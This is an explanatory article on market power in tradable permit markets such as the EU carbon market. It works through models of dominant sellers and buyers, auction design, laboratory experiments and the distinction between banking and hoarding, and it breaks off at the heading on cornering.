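# Market power, hoarding and price manipulation in permit markets

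## What is a permit market, and what would it mean to control one?

A permit market is a way of rationing something that many people share. A government sets a limit, the cap, on how much of a resource people may use in a given period. It divides the cap into permits, each worth one unit of use, and lets holders buy and sell them. The best-known permit markets deal with air pollution, where a permit is the right to emit one tonne or one pound of a gas. In carbon markets, permits are called allowances. Regulators have also used the method for fish, water and land. *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons* (Tietenberg, 2003) cites a 1999 survey that found 75 such programmes in fisheries and nine in air pollution.

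Permits are valuable and tradable, and in many of these markets people who pollute nothing can buy them. A rich enough buyer might acquire so many that everyone else would depend on that buyer for access to the resource. How realistic this is depends a good deal on how permits reach the market, who needs them, and by what date.

### Why governments cap shared resources

A boat owner who lands an extra tonne of fish keeps the whole value of the catch, but every boat in the fishery shares the loss of having fewer fish next year. Each owner therefore fishes harder than the owners as a group would choose. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this argument famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons". Ostrom Workshop's *Tragedy of the Commons* summarises his claim that, without some form of governance, people use the resource faster than it can recover and eventually destroy it. Clean air has the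 same problem, because a power station that vents its smoke saves the price of a filter while its neighbours breathe the smoke.

For decades, economists recommended taxing each unit of pollution. Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, explain that governments rarely did so because officials seldom know enough to set the right rate and firms dislike paying for both cleanup and the pollution that remains. In 1960, Ronald Coase reframed pollution as a problem of unclear property rights. Thomas Crocker (1966) and John Dales (1968) then each proposed transferable permits, under which the regulator would set the quantity of pollution and trading would determine the price.

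### One permit, from issue to surrender

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, is an example of a permit market. One allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, and the European Commission lowers the cap every year.

Governments give some new permits to firms for free and auction the rest. In 2025 they gave away 492 million and auctioned 589 million for about €43 billion, according to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), the yearly report of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Most industrial plants can apply for free permits. Plants that only generate electricity generally cannot, nor can municipal waste incinerators, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service.

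At an auction, bidders state how many permits they want and at what price. Only 47 firms bid in the EU's auctions in 2025, although more than 10,000 installations need permits, and ten bidders bought almost 90% of the permits sold. Buyers with no emissions of their own bought 77%. This concentration is less alarming than it looks. ESMA notes that many of these buyers belong to, or act for, firms that do pollute, and that most polluters buy too little and too seldom to keep auction experts on staff.

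Suppose a bank wins 1,000 permits in March 2026. This is a spot purchase, so the bank pays now and receives the permits almost at once in its account at the Union Registry, the official ledger. The bank is a financial participant, which means it never has to hand in permits. A cement maker, which is a compliance entity because it must hand in permits, expects to be 1,000 short for the year and wants to fix the price today without buying the permits yet. It buys a futures contract, an agreement to take delivery of a set number of permits on a set date at a price fixed in advance. One standard contract covers 1,000 permits, and the most heavily traded contracts expire in December. S&P Global quoted the December 2026 contract at €79.11 a tonne on 17 July 2026, so a cement maker buying one contract at that price would have fixed its bill at €79,110.

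The bank delivers the permits in December. The cement maker reports its 2026 emissions and then surrenders one permit for every tonne by the compliance date. MNI's *Carbon Monthly Policy Monitor*, a market calendar, lists the EU deadline as 30 September. In an example from Carbon Market Watch's *FAQ* (2024), an installation that emitted a million tonnes in 2023 had to surrender a million permits in 2024. Firms that fall short pay a fine, which the EU raised to €100 a tonne for its second trading phase, from 2008.

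Traders exchanged permits and contracts for 13.8 billion tonnes in 2025, about 13 times what the covered installations emitted. Almost none of the exchange trading was for immediate (spot) delivery. Many holders of December contracts also never take delivery, because they swap them for the next year's as expiry approaches. A list of permit owners therefore doesn't show who would profit from a price rise. A trader can bet heavily on the price without owning any permits, and a bank can own millions but gain little from a rise because it has already sold them forward. In ESMA's figures for 2025, banks and investment firms had on average sold about 423,000 more contracts than they had bought. The opposite position was held mostly by compliance entities and other non-financial firms, which had bought about 368,000 more than they had sold.

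Regulators can also limit how far prices fall or rise. A price floor is the lowest price at which they will sell permits at auction. Under a price ceiling, they sell extra permits from a reserve when the price reaches a preset high level, to limit further increases. California planned to put about 4% of its allowances into such a reserve, according to *Rules of the Game*, a study of the state's market by Cutter, Enion and colleagues. The EU's Market Stability Reserve responds to the number of unused permits in circulation rather than to their price. Because that number was high, the EU will move 190 million permits from auctions into the reserve over the year from September 2026, according to The Brussels Times article *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*.

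### The competitive benchmark

To judge whether someone has distorted a permit price, we need to know what the price would have been otherwise. Suppose firms A and B would each emit 10 units without a cap. If the cap is 10 units in total, they must cut 10 between them. Each firm's marginal abatement cost, the cost of cutting one more unit, is €1 times the number of units it has already cut, so cutting *q* units costs a firm *q*²/2 euros in total.

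If both firms take the permit price as given, as they would if each were one of hundreds, each keeps cutting until the next unit would cost more than a permit. At a price *p*, each firm cuts *p* units and needs 10 − *p* permits. Together they need 20 − 2*p*, and since only 10 permits exist, the price settles at €5. (At €4 they would want 12 permits, and at €6 only 8.) Each firm cuts 5 units at a cost of €12.50, for a total of €25. No other split costs less. If A cut 4 units and B cut 6, for example, the total would be €8 + €18 = €26.

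Suppose the government instead gives all 10 permits to A. Without trading, A would cut nothing and B would cut all its emissions, at a cost of €50. With trading, B buys 5 permits for €25 and spends €12.50 on its own cuts. A receives the €25, spends €12.50 on cuts, and ends up €12.50 ahead. B has good reason to object, but the price is still €5, each firm still cuts 5, and the total abatement cost is still €25.

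Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved in general that under perfect competition, trading meets the cap at the lowest possible cost, whoever receives the permits at the start. Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, point out that this result applied to permits defined by how much pollution reaches particular places. For permits to emit at the source, Montgomery's trading rule worked only from certain starting allocations, and Krupnick and colleagues had to loosen that rule to recover the full result. This matters little for carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but it matters for city smog, where the harm depends on location.

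The theorem has been politically useful because it implies that legislators can hand out permits to win votes without, in theory, raising the cost of the policy. Hahn and Stavins give an example from the US Senate in 1990, when extra permits for Ohio's coal-burning power companies secured Senator John Glenn's support.

All of this depends on no trader being able to move the price. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) describes market power as the ability of large players to move the price, alone or together. In the standard account, Robert Hahn's dominant-firm model of 1984, a large seller holds permits back and a large buyer buys too few. Once such a trader is present, the initial allocation of permits matters again.

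### Banking, hoarding and manipulation

Many firms hold permits that they do not need yet, mostly for ordinary reasons. A power station might burn less gas in a mild winter and keep its 1,000 spare permits for next year. This is called banking, and permit markets work poorly without it. The EU issued too many permits for the first phase of its carbon market and did not let firms carry them into the second, and the price fell to zero in 2007.

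Speculation means taking on risk in the hope of profiting from price changes. For example, a fund with no emissions might buy December futures because it expects lawmakers to tighten the cap. If they loosen it, the fund loses money. The fund doesn't need any power over the price to profit, but it does need to predict the price better than other traders.

Hoarding means holding more permits than a price-taking firm would, in order to raise the price or keep others short. For example, a steelmaker is hoarding if it would sensibly save 10,000 permits but saves 30,000 to make them scarce when its rivals come to buy. Hoarding is hard to prove because an outsider can see the 30,000 permits in the steelmaker's account but has to work out the 10,000 it would otherwise have saved.

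A trader corners a permit market by holding so many permits that other firms cannot get all they need without buying from that trader. Suppose firms need 100 permits by 30 September and only 110 exist. If a trader has bought 40 of them, only 70 are left for everyone else, and firms must get the other 30 from the trader. A squeeze means charging an inflated price during such a shortage, whether or not the seller planned the shortage. For example, after a drought has idled hydroelectric dams and gas plants have run all summer, a broker who happens to own the last spare permits can ask three times the August price.

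Manipulation is the broadest of these terms. Cutter and colleagues use it for attempts to profit by influencing permit prices, either by trading or by releasing information. Someone who buys futures, spreads a false story that the regulator will cancel an auction, and sells when the price rises has manipulated the market without ever holding many permits.

### Three kinds of control

A person controls a cap if, for at least one compliance period, they can set the permit price or decide who may use the resource. In practice, this could take three forms, which firms A and B can illustrate.

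One is control of the price. Suppose a trader owns 4 of the 10 permits and offers only 2 for sale. The firms now have 8 between them, so each must cut 6. The price rises from €5 to €6, and the total abatement cost rises from €25 to €36. But the trader takes in only €12 for the two permits, when selling all four at €5 would have brought in €20. Pushing up the price therefore leaves the trader worse off, unless the other two permits fetch a good price later or the trader has a side bet on the price.

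Control can also mean control of access. Suppose A owns all 10 permits and refuses to sell to B at any price. B must then cut all 10 units, which in this example means it stops emitting altogether, and the abatement bill doubles to €50. A gives up the €12.50 it would have gained by trading, so the refusal makes sense only if A gets something else from it, such as B's customers.

The last is to retire permits so that nobody uses them, which is legal and respectable. The EU's emissions trading directive, under *Provisions applying to aviation and stationary installations*, requires member states to cancel permits whenever the holder asks. Environmental groups have bought and retired permits in the American sulphur market, and the essay *Buy and Retire Polluters' Rights to Emit CO2* recommends the practice to donors as a cheap way to prevent emissions. Retiring a few permits hardly affects the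 price, but a buyer who retired all 10 in the example would have shut both firms down.

In all three cases, emissions stay within the cap. The price-setter and the retirer leave emissions at or below 10, and the firm that shuts out its rival leaves them at exactly 10. Banking can shift emissions from one year to another, but it cannot raise the total above the number of permits issued. The immediate harm is that firms pay more than they need to for the same air quality, or lose access to a resource they could have paid for, and the public may stop supporting the policy.

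Hoarding affects pollution indirectly and could raise or lower it. In the EU, a hoard that raises the price reduces emissions, which leaves more permits unused, so the Market Stability Reserve takes more out of later auctions. Under the rules in force in spring 2026, any permits in the reserve above 400 million became void, so a long hoard might have lowered total emissions permanently. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending that cancellation, according to *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market*, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles.

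On the other hand, high permit prices make cheating more tempting and give firms and voters a reason to demand a looser cap. Politicians set the cap and can change it, and Tietenberg calls it an oversimplification to treat it as fixed outside the system. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slower emission cuts from 2031, citing the competitiveness of European industry. The proposal was not a response to hoarding. *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* (Dwyer, 2026) reports that WWF and other analysts put the extra emissions at around 2 billion tonnes, which is roughly two years of all the emissions the system covers.

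## How does one large holder distort the price of permits?

In the example of firms A and B, the price settled at €5 because each firm took it as given. A firm that owned most of the permits could influence the price. Each extra permit it sold would lower the price it got for all the others, so it would have a reason to sell fewer.

In his doctoral thesis, *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (1981), Robert Hahn calculated how many fewer permits a large firm trades when it can influence the price. He later published the model as *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984). It has one large firm and a competitive fringe of many small firms that take the price as given. It covers a single period, so firms can't save permits for later, and it leaves out any effect on the markets where they sell their products.

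### One large seller or one large buyer

A is the large firm, and B now stands for a hundred small firms that together have the same emissions and costs as B had before. The government gives all 10 permits to A.

If A sells *x* permits, the small firms can emit *x* units between them and must cut the other 10 − *x*. They buy until a permit costs as much as cutting one more unit, so the price is *p* = 10 − *x*. Each extra permit A sells therefore lowers the price by €1.

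A takes in *x*(10 − *x*) from its sales. It must also cut one unit of its own emissions for each permit it gives up, which costs *x*²/2 in total. Its profit is 10*x* − 1.5*x*².

Suppose A plans to sell 3 permits at €7 and considers selling 4. The price would drop to €6, so A would earn €6 on the fourth permit but lose €1 on each of the other three. Its revenue would rise by only €3, from €21 to €24. Cutting the fourth unit of emissions would cost €3.50, so 4 is too many. A's profit is highest when marginal revenue, 10 − 2*x*, equals its marginal abatement cost, *x*, so it sells 3.33 permits at €6.67 each.

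Montero derives the condition for any cost curves. In simpler notation, the large firm sells until

*p* − *s* × *x* = its marginal abatement cost,

where *s* is the amount by which the price falls when it sells one more permit. A price-taking firm ignores the term *s* × *x* and sells until its marginal abatement cost equals the price.

Under competition, A sold 5 permits at €5. Now it cuts 3.33 units and the small firms cut 6.67, at a total cost of €5.56 + €22.22 = €27.78, up from €25. A's profit rises from €12.50 to €16.67. The small firms' bill for permits and cuts rises from €37.50 to €44.44. About 60% of that increase ends up with A, and the rest is waste, because the small firms are making expensive cuts that A could have made more cheaply. A abates less than is efficient, since it uses the permits that it does not sell. (One sentence in Montero's survey has such a seller abating more,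 but his equation gives less.)

Now suppose the small firms get all 10 permits. If A buys *y* of them, the small firms must cut *y* units, so the price is *y*. A pays *y*² for permits and (10 − *y*)²/2 for its own cuts. Its total bill is lowest when it buys 3.33 permits at €3.33 each. A then cuts 6.67 units and the small firms cut 3.33. Economists call a lone buyer like this a monopsonist. In this example, holding the price down brings the total abatement cost to €27.78, the same as when the monopolist pushes the price up.

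### The allocation that removes the distortion

The same calculation works for any starting allocation:

| Permits A receives | A's trade under competition | A's trade with market power | Price | Total abatement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buys 5 | buys 3.33 | €3.33 | €27.78 |
| 2 | buys 3 | buys 2 | €4.00 | €26.00 |
| 5 | none | none | €5.00 | €25.00 |
| 8 | sells 3 | sells 2 | €6.00 | €26.00 |
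| 10 | sells 5 | sells 3.33 | €6.67 | €27.78 |

The distortion vanishes when A receives exactly the 5 permits that it would use under competition. A then neither buys nor sells permits, so it has nothing to gain from changing the price. Hahn stressed that a firm's influence on the price depends on how many permits it wants to trade, and that a large polluter does not necessarily have market power. A power company could receive half of all the permits in a market without distorting the price, provided it needs them all to cover its own emissions.

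In principle, a regulator could keep a dominant firm from distorting the price by giving it as many free permits as it would use under competition. But that number depends on abatement costs, which firms know better than officials do. It also changes with conditions such as fuel supply. In Hahn's simulations of a sulphur permit market in Los Angeles, the largest emitter would have used 43% of the permits under one air-quality target if natural gas was scarce, but only 29% if it was plentiful.

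Politics also interferes with permit markets. Hahn and Noll (1982), in *Tradable Air Pollution Permits in the Overall Regulatory System*, estimated that Los Angeles sulphur permits would be worth about $60 million a year at the emissions level then allowed, while making them tradable would save less than $10 million a year in abatement costs. Firms therefore had far more at stake in who received the permits than in how well the market worked.

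The allocation needs to be only roughly right to keep waste small, because the wasted cost in the example grows with the square of the error. Giving A one permit too many wastes €0.11, while giving it five too many wastes €2.78. The price is more sensitive to the error. If A gets 8 permits instead of 5, the total abatement cost rises by 4% but the price rises by 20%. A dominant firm can therefore take a good deal of money from its trading partners while adding little to the cost of meeting the cap.

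A trader with no emissions has no use for the permits it withholds, so the trader who owned 4 of the 10 permits took in less by holding back 2 of them. Withholding 2 would still bring in less if it owned all 10, because selling 8 at €6 brings in €48, while selling all 10 at €5 brings in €50.

A looser cap would make it profitable for the trader to withhold permits. If there were 16 permits, selling them all at €2 each would bring in €32, while selling only 10 would raise the price to €5 and bring in €50. A generous cap lowers the price if all the permits are sold, but a trader who owns them all can still raise it by selling fewer.

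### Hahn's estimates for Los Angeles

Hahn applied the model to a proposed market in permits to emit sulphur oxides, the pollutants from burning fuels that contain sulphur. His calculation appears in *Implementing Tradable Emissions Permits for Sulfur Oxides Emissions* (Cass, Hahn and Noll, 1982), a report for the California Air Resources Board. Each permit would have allowed a firm to emit one ton on one day, and the cap was 149 tons a day, low enough to meet state and federal air standards.

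He treated an electric utility, the largest permit user in his simulation of a competitive market, as the dominant firm and the other firms as the fringe. He calculated from estimates of abatement costs that the fringe would want 73 + 154,000/*P* permits a day at a price of *P* dollars. The 73 tons were emissions that these firms had no known way to control.

Under competition, the utility would use about 36 permits a day and the price would be about $3,900, in 1977 dollars. If the utility received no permits and had to buy them all, it could hold the price down to about $3,200. If the other firms received only enough permits for the 73 tons of emissions they could not control and the utility received the rest, the price would rise to about $21,000.

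So the utility could lower the price by about 18% as a buyer but raise it more than fivefold as a seller. The two effects were equal in the example of A and B, but they differ here because of the 73 tons. By Hahn's formula, raising the price from $3,900 to $21,000 reduces the other firms' demand only from about 112 permits to about 80. If those firms received fewer than 73 permits, the utility could in theory charge any price, although Hahn noted that firms would shut down if the price rose high enough.

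The cost of meeting the cap varied much less than the permit price. Total abatement spending stayed at around $490 million a year until the utility received more than about 60 permits a day. The regulator could therefore have made a fairly large allocation mistake without wasting much money, as long as it did not make the utility a big seller.

Hahn had found a similar pattern in his thesis, where he simulated the utility as the only buyer under various gas supplies and air-quality targets. In one case the utility's market power cut the permit price from $420 to $210, but total abatement costs rose by only 0 to 10% across all the cases. The cost of cutting another ton was much the same over a wide range of cuts, so it mattered little which firm made them. He warned that small changes in the cost estimates could change these increases considerably.

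Cass and colleagues also describe a 1974 study of eight towns discharging waste into the Mohawk River in New York State. There too, a buyer who could control the permit price barely changed it, because of the shape of the towns' treatment costs.

These figures come from simulations of markets that did not exist. Hahn also assumed that the utility would use its market power to the full, and did not settle how to tell whether a real firm had any. The figures still show that the danger depends heavily on how easily other firms can do without permits.

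### Several large traders

Many markets have more than one large participant. Four firms received 43% of the permits for the first phase of the American sulphur market, from 1995 to 1999. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, allocated about a third of the industrialised countries' permits to the United States and a fifth to Russia.

Countries have ways to move the price that firms do not. Montero points out that a country can reduce its firms' demand for permits by subsidising renewable energy, and can restrict the supply to foreigners by taxing permit exports. A government could defend either policy on environmental grounds, especially if it spent the export tax revenue on clean technology, so outsiders would find it hard to prove that it meant to manipulate the price.

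Westskog (1996), in *Market Power in a System of Tradeable CO2 Quotas*, extended Hahn's model to several large countries, after Hahn's thesis had covered the case of two large firms. Each large country decides how many permits to buy or sell, taking the other large countries' trades as given, and the small countries take the price as given. Like A, each large country trades less than the efficient amount. The outcome is efficient only if each large country starts with exactly the permits it would use under competition.

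This approach fails when the fringe is small. In Montero's example, two large firms would each emit 1 unit without a cap. One has a permit for its unit, the other has none, and the efficient trade is half a permit. With a fringe as big as either firm, the model predicts that the seller will sell a quarter of a permit. If the fringe is a thousandth of that size, sales fall to 0.0005 of a permit. The seller then cuts almost none of its emissions while the buyer cuts almost all of its own, and total abatement costs are twice what they would be if the two firms bargained.

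The two large firms in the model can trade only at a price set by the fringe, and when the fringe is tiny, that price is extremely sensitive to their trades. If either firm sold even a few permits, the price would collapse. In reality, the two firms would negotiate a deal directly with each other.

In *Bilateral Oligopoly, Private Information, and Pollution Permit Markets*, Malueg and Yates (2009) treated every firm as a strategic trader, with no fringe of price-takers. Each firm sends a market maker a straight-line schedule of how many permits it would buy or sell at each price, and the market maker finds the price at which purchases equal sales. Buyers understate how much they want permits, hoping to lower the price, and sellers overstate how much they want to keep theirs.

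Suppose there are only two firms, A with all 10 permits and B with none. Each can shift its whole schedule up or down but must report the slope honestly. They trade 2.5 permits instead of 5, and the total abatement cost rises to €31.25, compared with €27.78 when only A was strategic. The price is still €5, because B's efforts to lower it cancel A's efforts to raise it. In Malueg and Yates's model, the price is always the competitive one, no matter how few firms there are or who receives the permits. An investigator would therefore have to look at how little the firms traded, because checking prices alone would reveal nothing wrong.

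Montero also objects to this model because it lets each firm alter only one number in its schedule, a restriction he thinks has no justification except convenience. If firms could also choose the slope, there would probably be many possible equilibria, including the perfectly competitive one. Economists could not then predict which one a real market would reach, or easily tell how much of any observed distortion came from the initial allocation of permits. A regulator would need to know that before changing the allocation.

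### Market power in auctions

Large bidders can distort an auction too. In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same clearing price. If A and the small firms all bid honestly for the 10 permits, the price is €5 and each side gets 5 permits. A pays €25 for permits and €12.50 for cuts, a total of €37.50.

A can do better by shading its bids, which means asking for fewer permits than it wants at that price. If it asks for only 3.33 permits, the clearing price falls to €3.33 and A's total bill falls to €33.33. This is the same result as when A bought from the small firms, because A again gives up some permits to make the rest cheaper.

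Hahn showed that a large bidder generally profits from understating its demand if it knows everyone else's demand and nobody can trade after the auction. He doubted that either condition holds in practice. But a bidder may not need to be very large to lower the price. As Montero recounts, the economist Robert Wilson showed in 1979 that prices in such auctions can settle far below the competitive level even with many bidders.

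If permits can be traded after the auction, A can skip the auction and buy from the winners. In the example, the small firms want all 10 permits only if they are free, so the auction price falls to zero if they bid only for their own needs. A then buys 3.33 permits from them at €3.33 each. Its total bill is still €33.33, but the government earns nothing instead of the €50 it would have earned from honest bidding.

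A price of zero would not last long in a real auction open to speculators, because anyone who expected to resell permits to A at €3.33 would bid up to that amount. This bidding would restore much of the government's revenue, but it would not by itself raise A's bill, which depends only on the resale price. Montero offers the case as an illustration and leaves open what would happen with two or more large firms.

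Hahn and Noll proposed a different kind of auction for Los Angeles, partly because they calculated that free allocation there would leave the buying side of the market highly concentrated. *Designing a Market for Tradable Emissions Permits* (1982) describes an auction that raises no net revenue for the state. Each firm receives a provisional allocation of permits, must offer all of them for sale, and bids for the number it wants. It pays the clearing price for each permit it ends up with and receives the same price for each one in its provisional allocation.

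This "Zero Revenue Auction" would make every firm a buyer and produce a public price, but it would not remove A's incentive to distort that price. If A's provisional allocation is all 10 permits, its net income is the price times the number it gives up, as in Hahn's model. A would overstate its needs by asking to keep 6.67 permits, and the price would again be €6.67.

Montero's solution is to run the auction as usual and then give each bidder a rebate, so that each firm ends up paying only the cost its purchases impose on other bidders. If A bought nothing, the small firms would have all 10 permits and would not have to cut emissions. The first permit A buys therefore costs them almost nothing, while the fifth forces them to make a cut that costs almost €5. A's 5 permits cost them €12.50 in total, so A gets back €12.50 of the €25 it paid.

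A no longer gains by shading its bids. If it bids honestly, it pays €12.50 for permits and €12.50 to cut its own emissions, for a total of €25. If it bid for only 3.33 permits, it would pay €5.56 for them and €22.22 for cuts, for a total of €27.78. If it exaggerated its demand and ended up with 6 permits, the total would be €26. In each case A's total equals the abatement cost of the whole market, so A can minimise its own costs only by minimising the market's. It also has no reason to wait for the resale market.

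The scheme also works under collusion, at least in terms of abatement costs. Firms in a cartel would bid as if they were one firm and then divide the permits efficiently. But if every bidder joined the cartel and the number of permits was fixed, they could get all the permits for nothing.

Large bidders receive most of the rebates, which could make it hard to win support for the scheme. In the example, A pays an average of €2.50 per permit, while the small firms pay almost the full €5 because none of them has a noticeable effect on the others.

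Three pulp and paper mills and two wastewater plants discharge organic waste along 18 kilometres of the Bío-Bío River in southern Chile. In Montero's simulation for the river, the smallest source would receive a rebate of $38 and one of the mills would receive $577,913.

The simulated auction would still cost these five polluters less than a uniform discharge standard that kept the same amount of oxygen in the water, at $6.2 million a year instead of $11.7 million. Only the mill with the large rebate would pay more than under the standard. Most of the saving comes from replacing expensive abatement with cheap abatement, which any auction with honest bidding would also do. The rebates are there to make firms bid honestly. Montero would also return some of the remaining revenue, basing each firm's share on what the others would have paid without it, so that no firm could influence its own share.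 This would reduce net payments for permits to about 10% of abatement costs.

### Laboratory tests

All these models assume that a large trader can work out the most profitable strategy and make others accept it. Economists have tested this by paying people to trade under controlled conditions. Cass and colleagues review the early experiments. In one from 1977, Charles Plott had people trade a good they could buy only if they also held a licence for it, much as a factory needs permits to operate. They traded in a double auction, where both buyers and sellers can call out prices, and the market came close to the competitive outcome. The experiment tested whether licences work, but it did not test whether one trader could dominate the market.

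In 1981, Vernon Smith reported harder tests, in which one seller faced five buyers. The seller failed to reach the monopoly outcome, and in some cases the market reached the competitive one. Groups that conspired often earned less than they would have under competition. A plausible explanation is that once a seller lowers the price to sell a few more units, buyers learn to wait for the next reduction.

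When the trading format let buyers post bids that the seller had to take or leave, the seller had less power, but the market still did not reach the competitive outcome. Plott found in a 1981 review that prices were generally higher under posted pricing than under other formats. A permit owner who can quote a price and refuse to haggle may therefore be in a stronger position than one who trades on a busy exchange. However, Smith's experiments were not permit markets, and his seller could not use unsold goods to avoid abatement costs, whereas a polluter can use spare permits that way.

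Schnier, Doyle and colleagues (2014), in *Bilateral Oligopoly in Pollution Permit Markets*, tested Malueg and Yates's model by varying the size of the market and how much the firms differed from one another. Participants recognised that they could gain by misstating their demand or supply, but they exploited this less than the theory predicts. Efficiency also did not depend on the size of the market, although the model predicts that more traders will lead to more honest bids and less waste. Adding participants may therefore be a less reliable remedy for market power than the theory implies.

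## When does saving permits become hoarding, and can the market be cornered?

Hahn's model covers a single period, so a dominant firm must use any permits it holds back or lose them. Banking makes withholding cheaper because the firm can hold permits back now and sell them later. Distinguishing this kind of hoarding from ordinary saving requires knowing how many permits a price-taking firm would keep.

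### How many permits would an honest saver keep?

In this example, firms A and B again each have 10 units of emissions and a marginal abatement cost of €1 times the number of units already cut. The government issues 14 permits this year and only 6 next year, and the interest rate is 10%. If permits expire at the end of the year, the firms must cut 6 units this year and 14 next year, so the price is €3 this year and €7 next year.

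If firms can save permits, those prices cannot last, because anyone could buy a permit for €3 and sell it a year later for €7. Firms buy permits this year and save them, which raises this year's price and lowers next year's until saving a permit earns no more than the 10% a bank would pay. The prices settle at €4.76 this year and €5.24 next year. Firms carry over about 3.5 permits, and the total abatement cost, in today's money, falls from €53.55 to €47.62.

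In a market of price-takers, the permit price rises at the rate of interest as long as anyone is saving permits. The economist Harold Hotelling worked out this rule in 1931 for mines and oil wells, whose owners leave a resource in the ground only if it gains value as fast as money in the bank. Once firms have used up their saved permits, the price depends on the cost of meeting each year's cap.

The rule gives a rough test for hoarding. A price-taker that expects permits to gain value more slowly than money in the bank will sell any it doesn't need. A holder that keeps spare permits may know something others don't, may be insuring against a bad year, or may be trying to move the price.

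Inactivity alone is weak evidence of whether a firm is saving or hoarding permits. *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* (2026) models a firm that chooses its emissions, permit purchases and savings over two periods. In this model, without trading costs, the firm would trade in neither period only if its initial permits happened to match its cheapest plan exactly. A firm that never trades is therefore probably not minimising its costs, but inattention or trading costs could explain that as easily as a wish to hoard.

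### A large holder that sells slowly

*Market power in an exhaustible resource market* (Liski and Montero, 2009) models a market with one large polluter and a group of small ones, all of which can save permits. The regulator hands out a large stock of permits at the start and then a smaller, fixed number each year. Firms draw on the stock until it runs out, and each firm can see how much of it the others hold.

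The outcome depends on whether the large firm has more or less than its efficient share of the stock, meaning the part it would use for its own emissions under perfect competition. If it has more, it sells permits, but too slowly. The price starts too high, but at first it still rises at the rate of interest, because the small firms hold permits too and would sell them if the price rose any more slowly. The small firms run out first, and the price then rises more slowly than the rate of interest. The large firm goes on holding permits that a price-taker would sell, because selling faster would push the price down.

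In Liski and Montero's numerical example, the large firm would emit 2 units a year without a cap, and so would the small firms together. Each side gets 1 permit a year, and there is an extra stock of 5. Marginal abatement cost equals the number of units cut, and the interest rate is 10% a year. When the stock is gone, each side cuts 1 unit a year and the price is 1. The results depend on who gets the stock:

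| Who gets the stock | Starting price | Years until it runs out | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each (the competitive case) | 0.449 | 8.0 | none |
| All to the small firms | 0.429 | 8.5 | 7% |
| All to the large firm | 0.694 | 9.5 | 28% |

A large firm that owns the whole stock raises the starting price by 55%. At the start, the small firms cut 0.69 units a year and the large firm only about 0.39, which is the same kind of waste as in Hahn's model. The equations here imply that the price rises by about 3% a year at first and 5% near the end, well below the 10% interest rate.

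An investigator would struggle to spot that gap in a real market. The model assumes everyone knows the future, and as Liski and Montero note, uncertainty gives firms another reason to save. A power company that fears a cold winter may keep spare permits even if it expects the price to stay flat. News can also move the price enough to hide a slow trend. The price of American sulphur permits rose fourfold in 2004–05, when the government proposed much tighter limits.

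### Why a large buyer gains so little

In the one-period example of A and the small firms, a dominant buyer did as much damage as a dominant seller. When permits can be saved, the large buyer has much less power over the price. If it starts with none of the stock, it lowers the starting price by only 4%, from 0.449 to 0.429.

The large firm cannot promise to stop buying. If it could trade only once, it would buy 1.79 units of the stock instead of the efficient 2.5, and the starting price would be about 0.40. But it would later run short and want to buy more, which would push the price up. The small firms expect this, so they refuse to sell at 0.40 and wait. Ronald Coase described the seller's version of this problem in 1972. A monopolist selling a durable good, such as land, struggles to charge a high price because customers expect a discount later.

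The buyer can still hold the price down a little by delaying its purchases, which postpones the day the stock runs out and the price reaches 1. In the meantime, the buyer has to make cuts that cost more than permits would. The small firms also keep using up the stock, which shortens the delay.

A large seller, by contrast, gains from trading repeatedly. It would raise the starting price to about 0.55 if it could sell only once, but it can raise it to 0.694 by selling gradually.

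These results change the advice to regulators. Moving permits from a large firm to small ones can backfire in Hahn's model, but in Liski and Montero's it makes market power less likely. This strengthens the case for auctions, because a polluter that has to buy all its permits is on the side of the market with less power.

That reassurance does not apply to a trader with no emissions. Its efficient share is zero, so every permit it holds is for sale, and it acts as a seller in the model. But unlike the model's seller, which gets its permits for free, an outsider has to buy them. If the small firms knew that the outsider would raise the price to 0.694, they would not sell to it at 0.449. An open attempt to buy up the stock should therefore be unprofitable, so a would-be hoarder needs either secrecy or sellers who misjudge what it is doing.

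The problem can persist even when there are several large sellers. In Liski and Montero's model, each of two large sellers saves more permits than it would if the other behaved competitively, because it hopes for a bigger share of later sales. Two large buyers interfere with each other, since each benefits when the other delays its purchases. One remedy is to require large holders to sell part of their stock forward at fixed prices, so that they gain less from a later price rise.

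### Evidence from the American sulphur market

The US Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, gave power companies a generous number of sulphur permits for its first five years and far fewer afterwards. The companies used 26.4 million of the first 38.1 million permits and saved about 11.65 million. Many observers thought they were saving too much.

Ellerman and Montero (2007), in *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking*, compared the programme's first eight years with a model of efficient saving and found that the companies had saved reasonable amounts. A hoarder would have shifted emissions from earlier years to later ones, but Montero reports that the actual path of emissions was reasonably close to the competitive one.

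Liski and Montero looked for market power among the four companies that received 43% of the permits for 1995–99: American Electric Power, Southern Company, FirstEnergy and Allegheny Power. From 2000 the companies' emissions exceeded their yearly allocations, and they covered the difference with the large surpluses that might have looked like a hoard at the end of 1999. Leaving aside any trades, the four had only 1.11 million permits left by 2003, out of 6.47 million in the whole market.

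Liski and Montero projected that the market's savings would run out around 2012. From 1995 until then, each of the four companies would need more permits than it received, so all four were on the weaker, buying side. They did not seem to be holding the price down either, since a buyer trying to do that would never sell permits. By the end of 2000, American Electric Power had sold about 1.1 million and Southern Company about 1.5 million.

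The study found no sign of market power, but Liski and Montero stress that it was not a formal test. A formal test would compare the permit price with the companies' marginal abatement costs. The four companies also needed their permits to run power stations. Their record shows that a 43% share can be harmless when the holders need the permits themselves, but it gives little indication of what a trader without emissions would do with the same share.

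The first phase of the EU market offers a weak hint in the other direction. The price stayed fairly high for some time before the surplus drove it to zero, and *Pollution permits, Strategic Trading and Dynamic Technology Adoption* (2011) suggests that firms with spare permits held some back rather than sell them cheaply. That is a conjecture, and the price would also have stayed high if firms did not yet know how large the surplus was.

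### How a corner works

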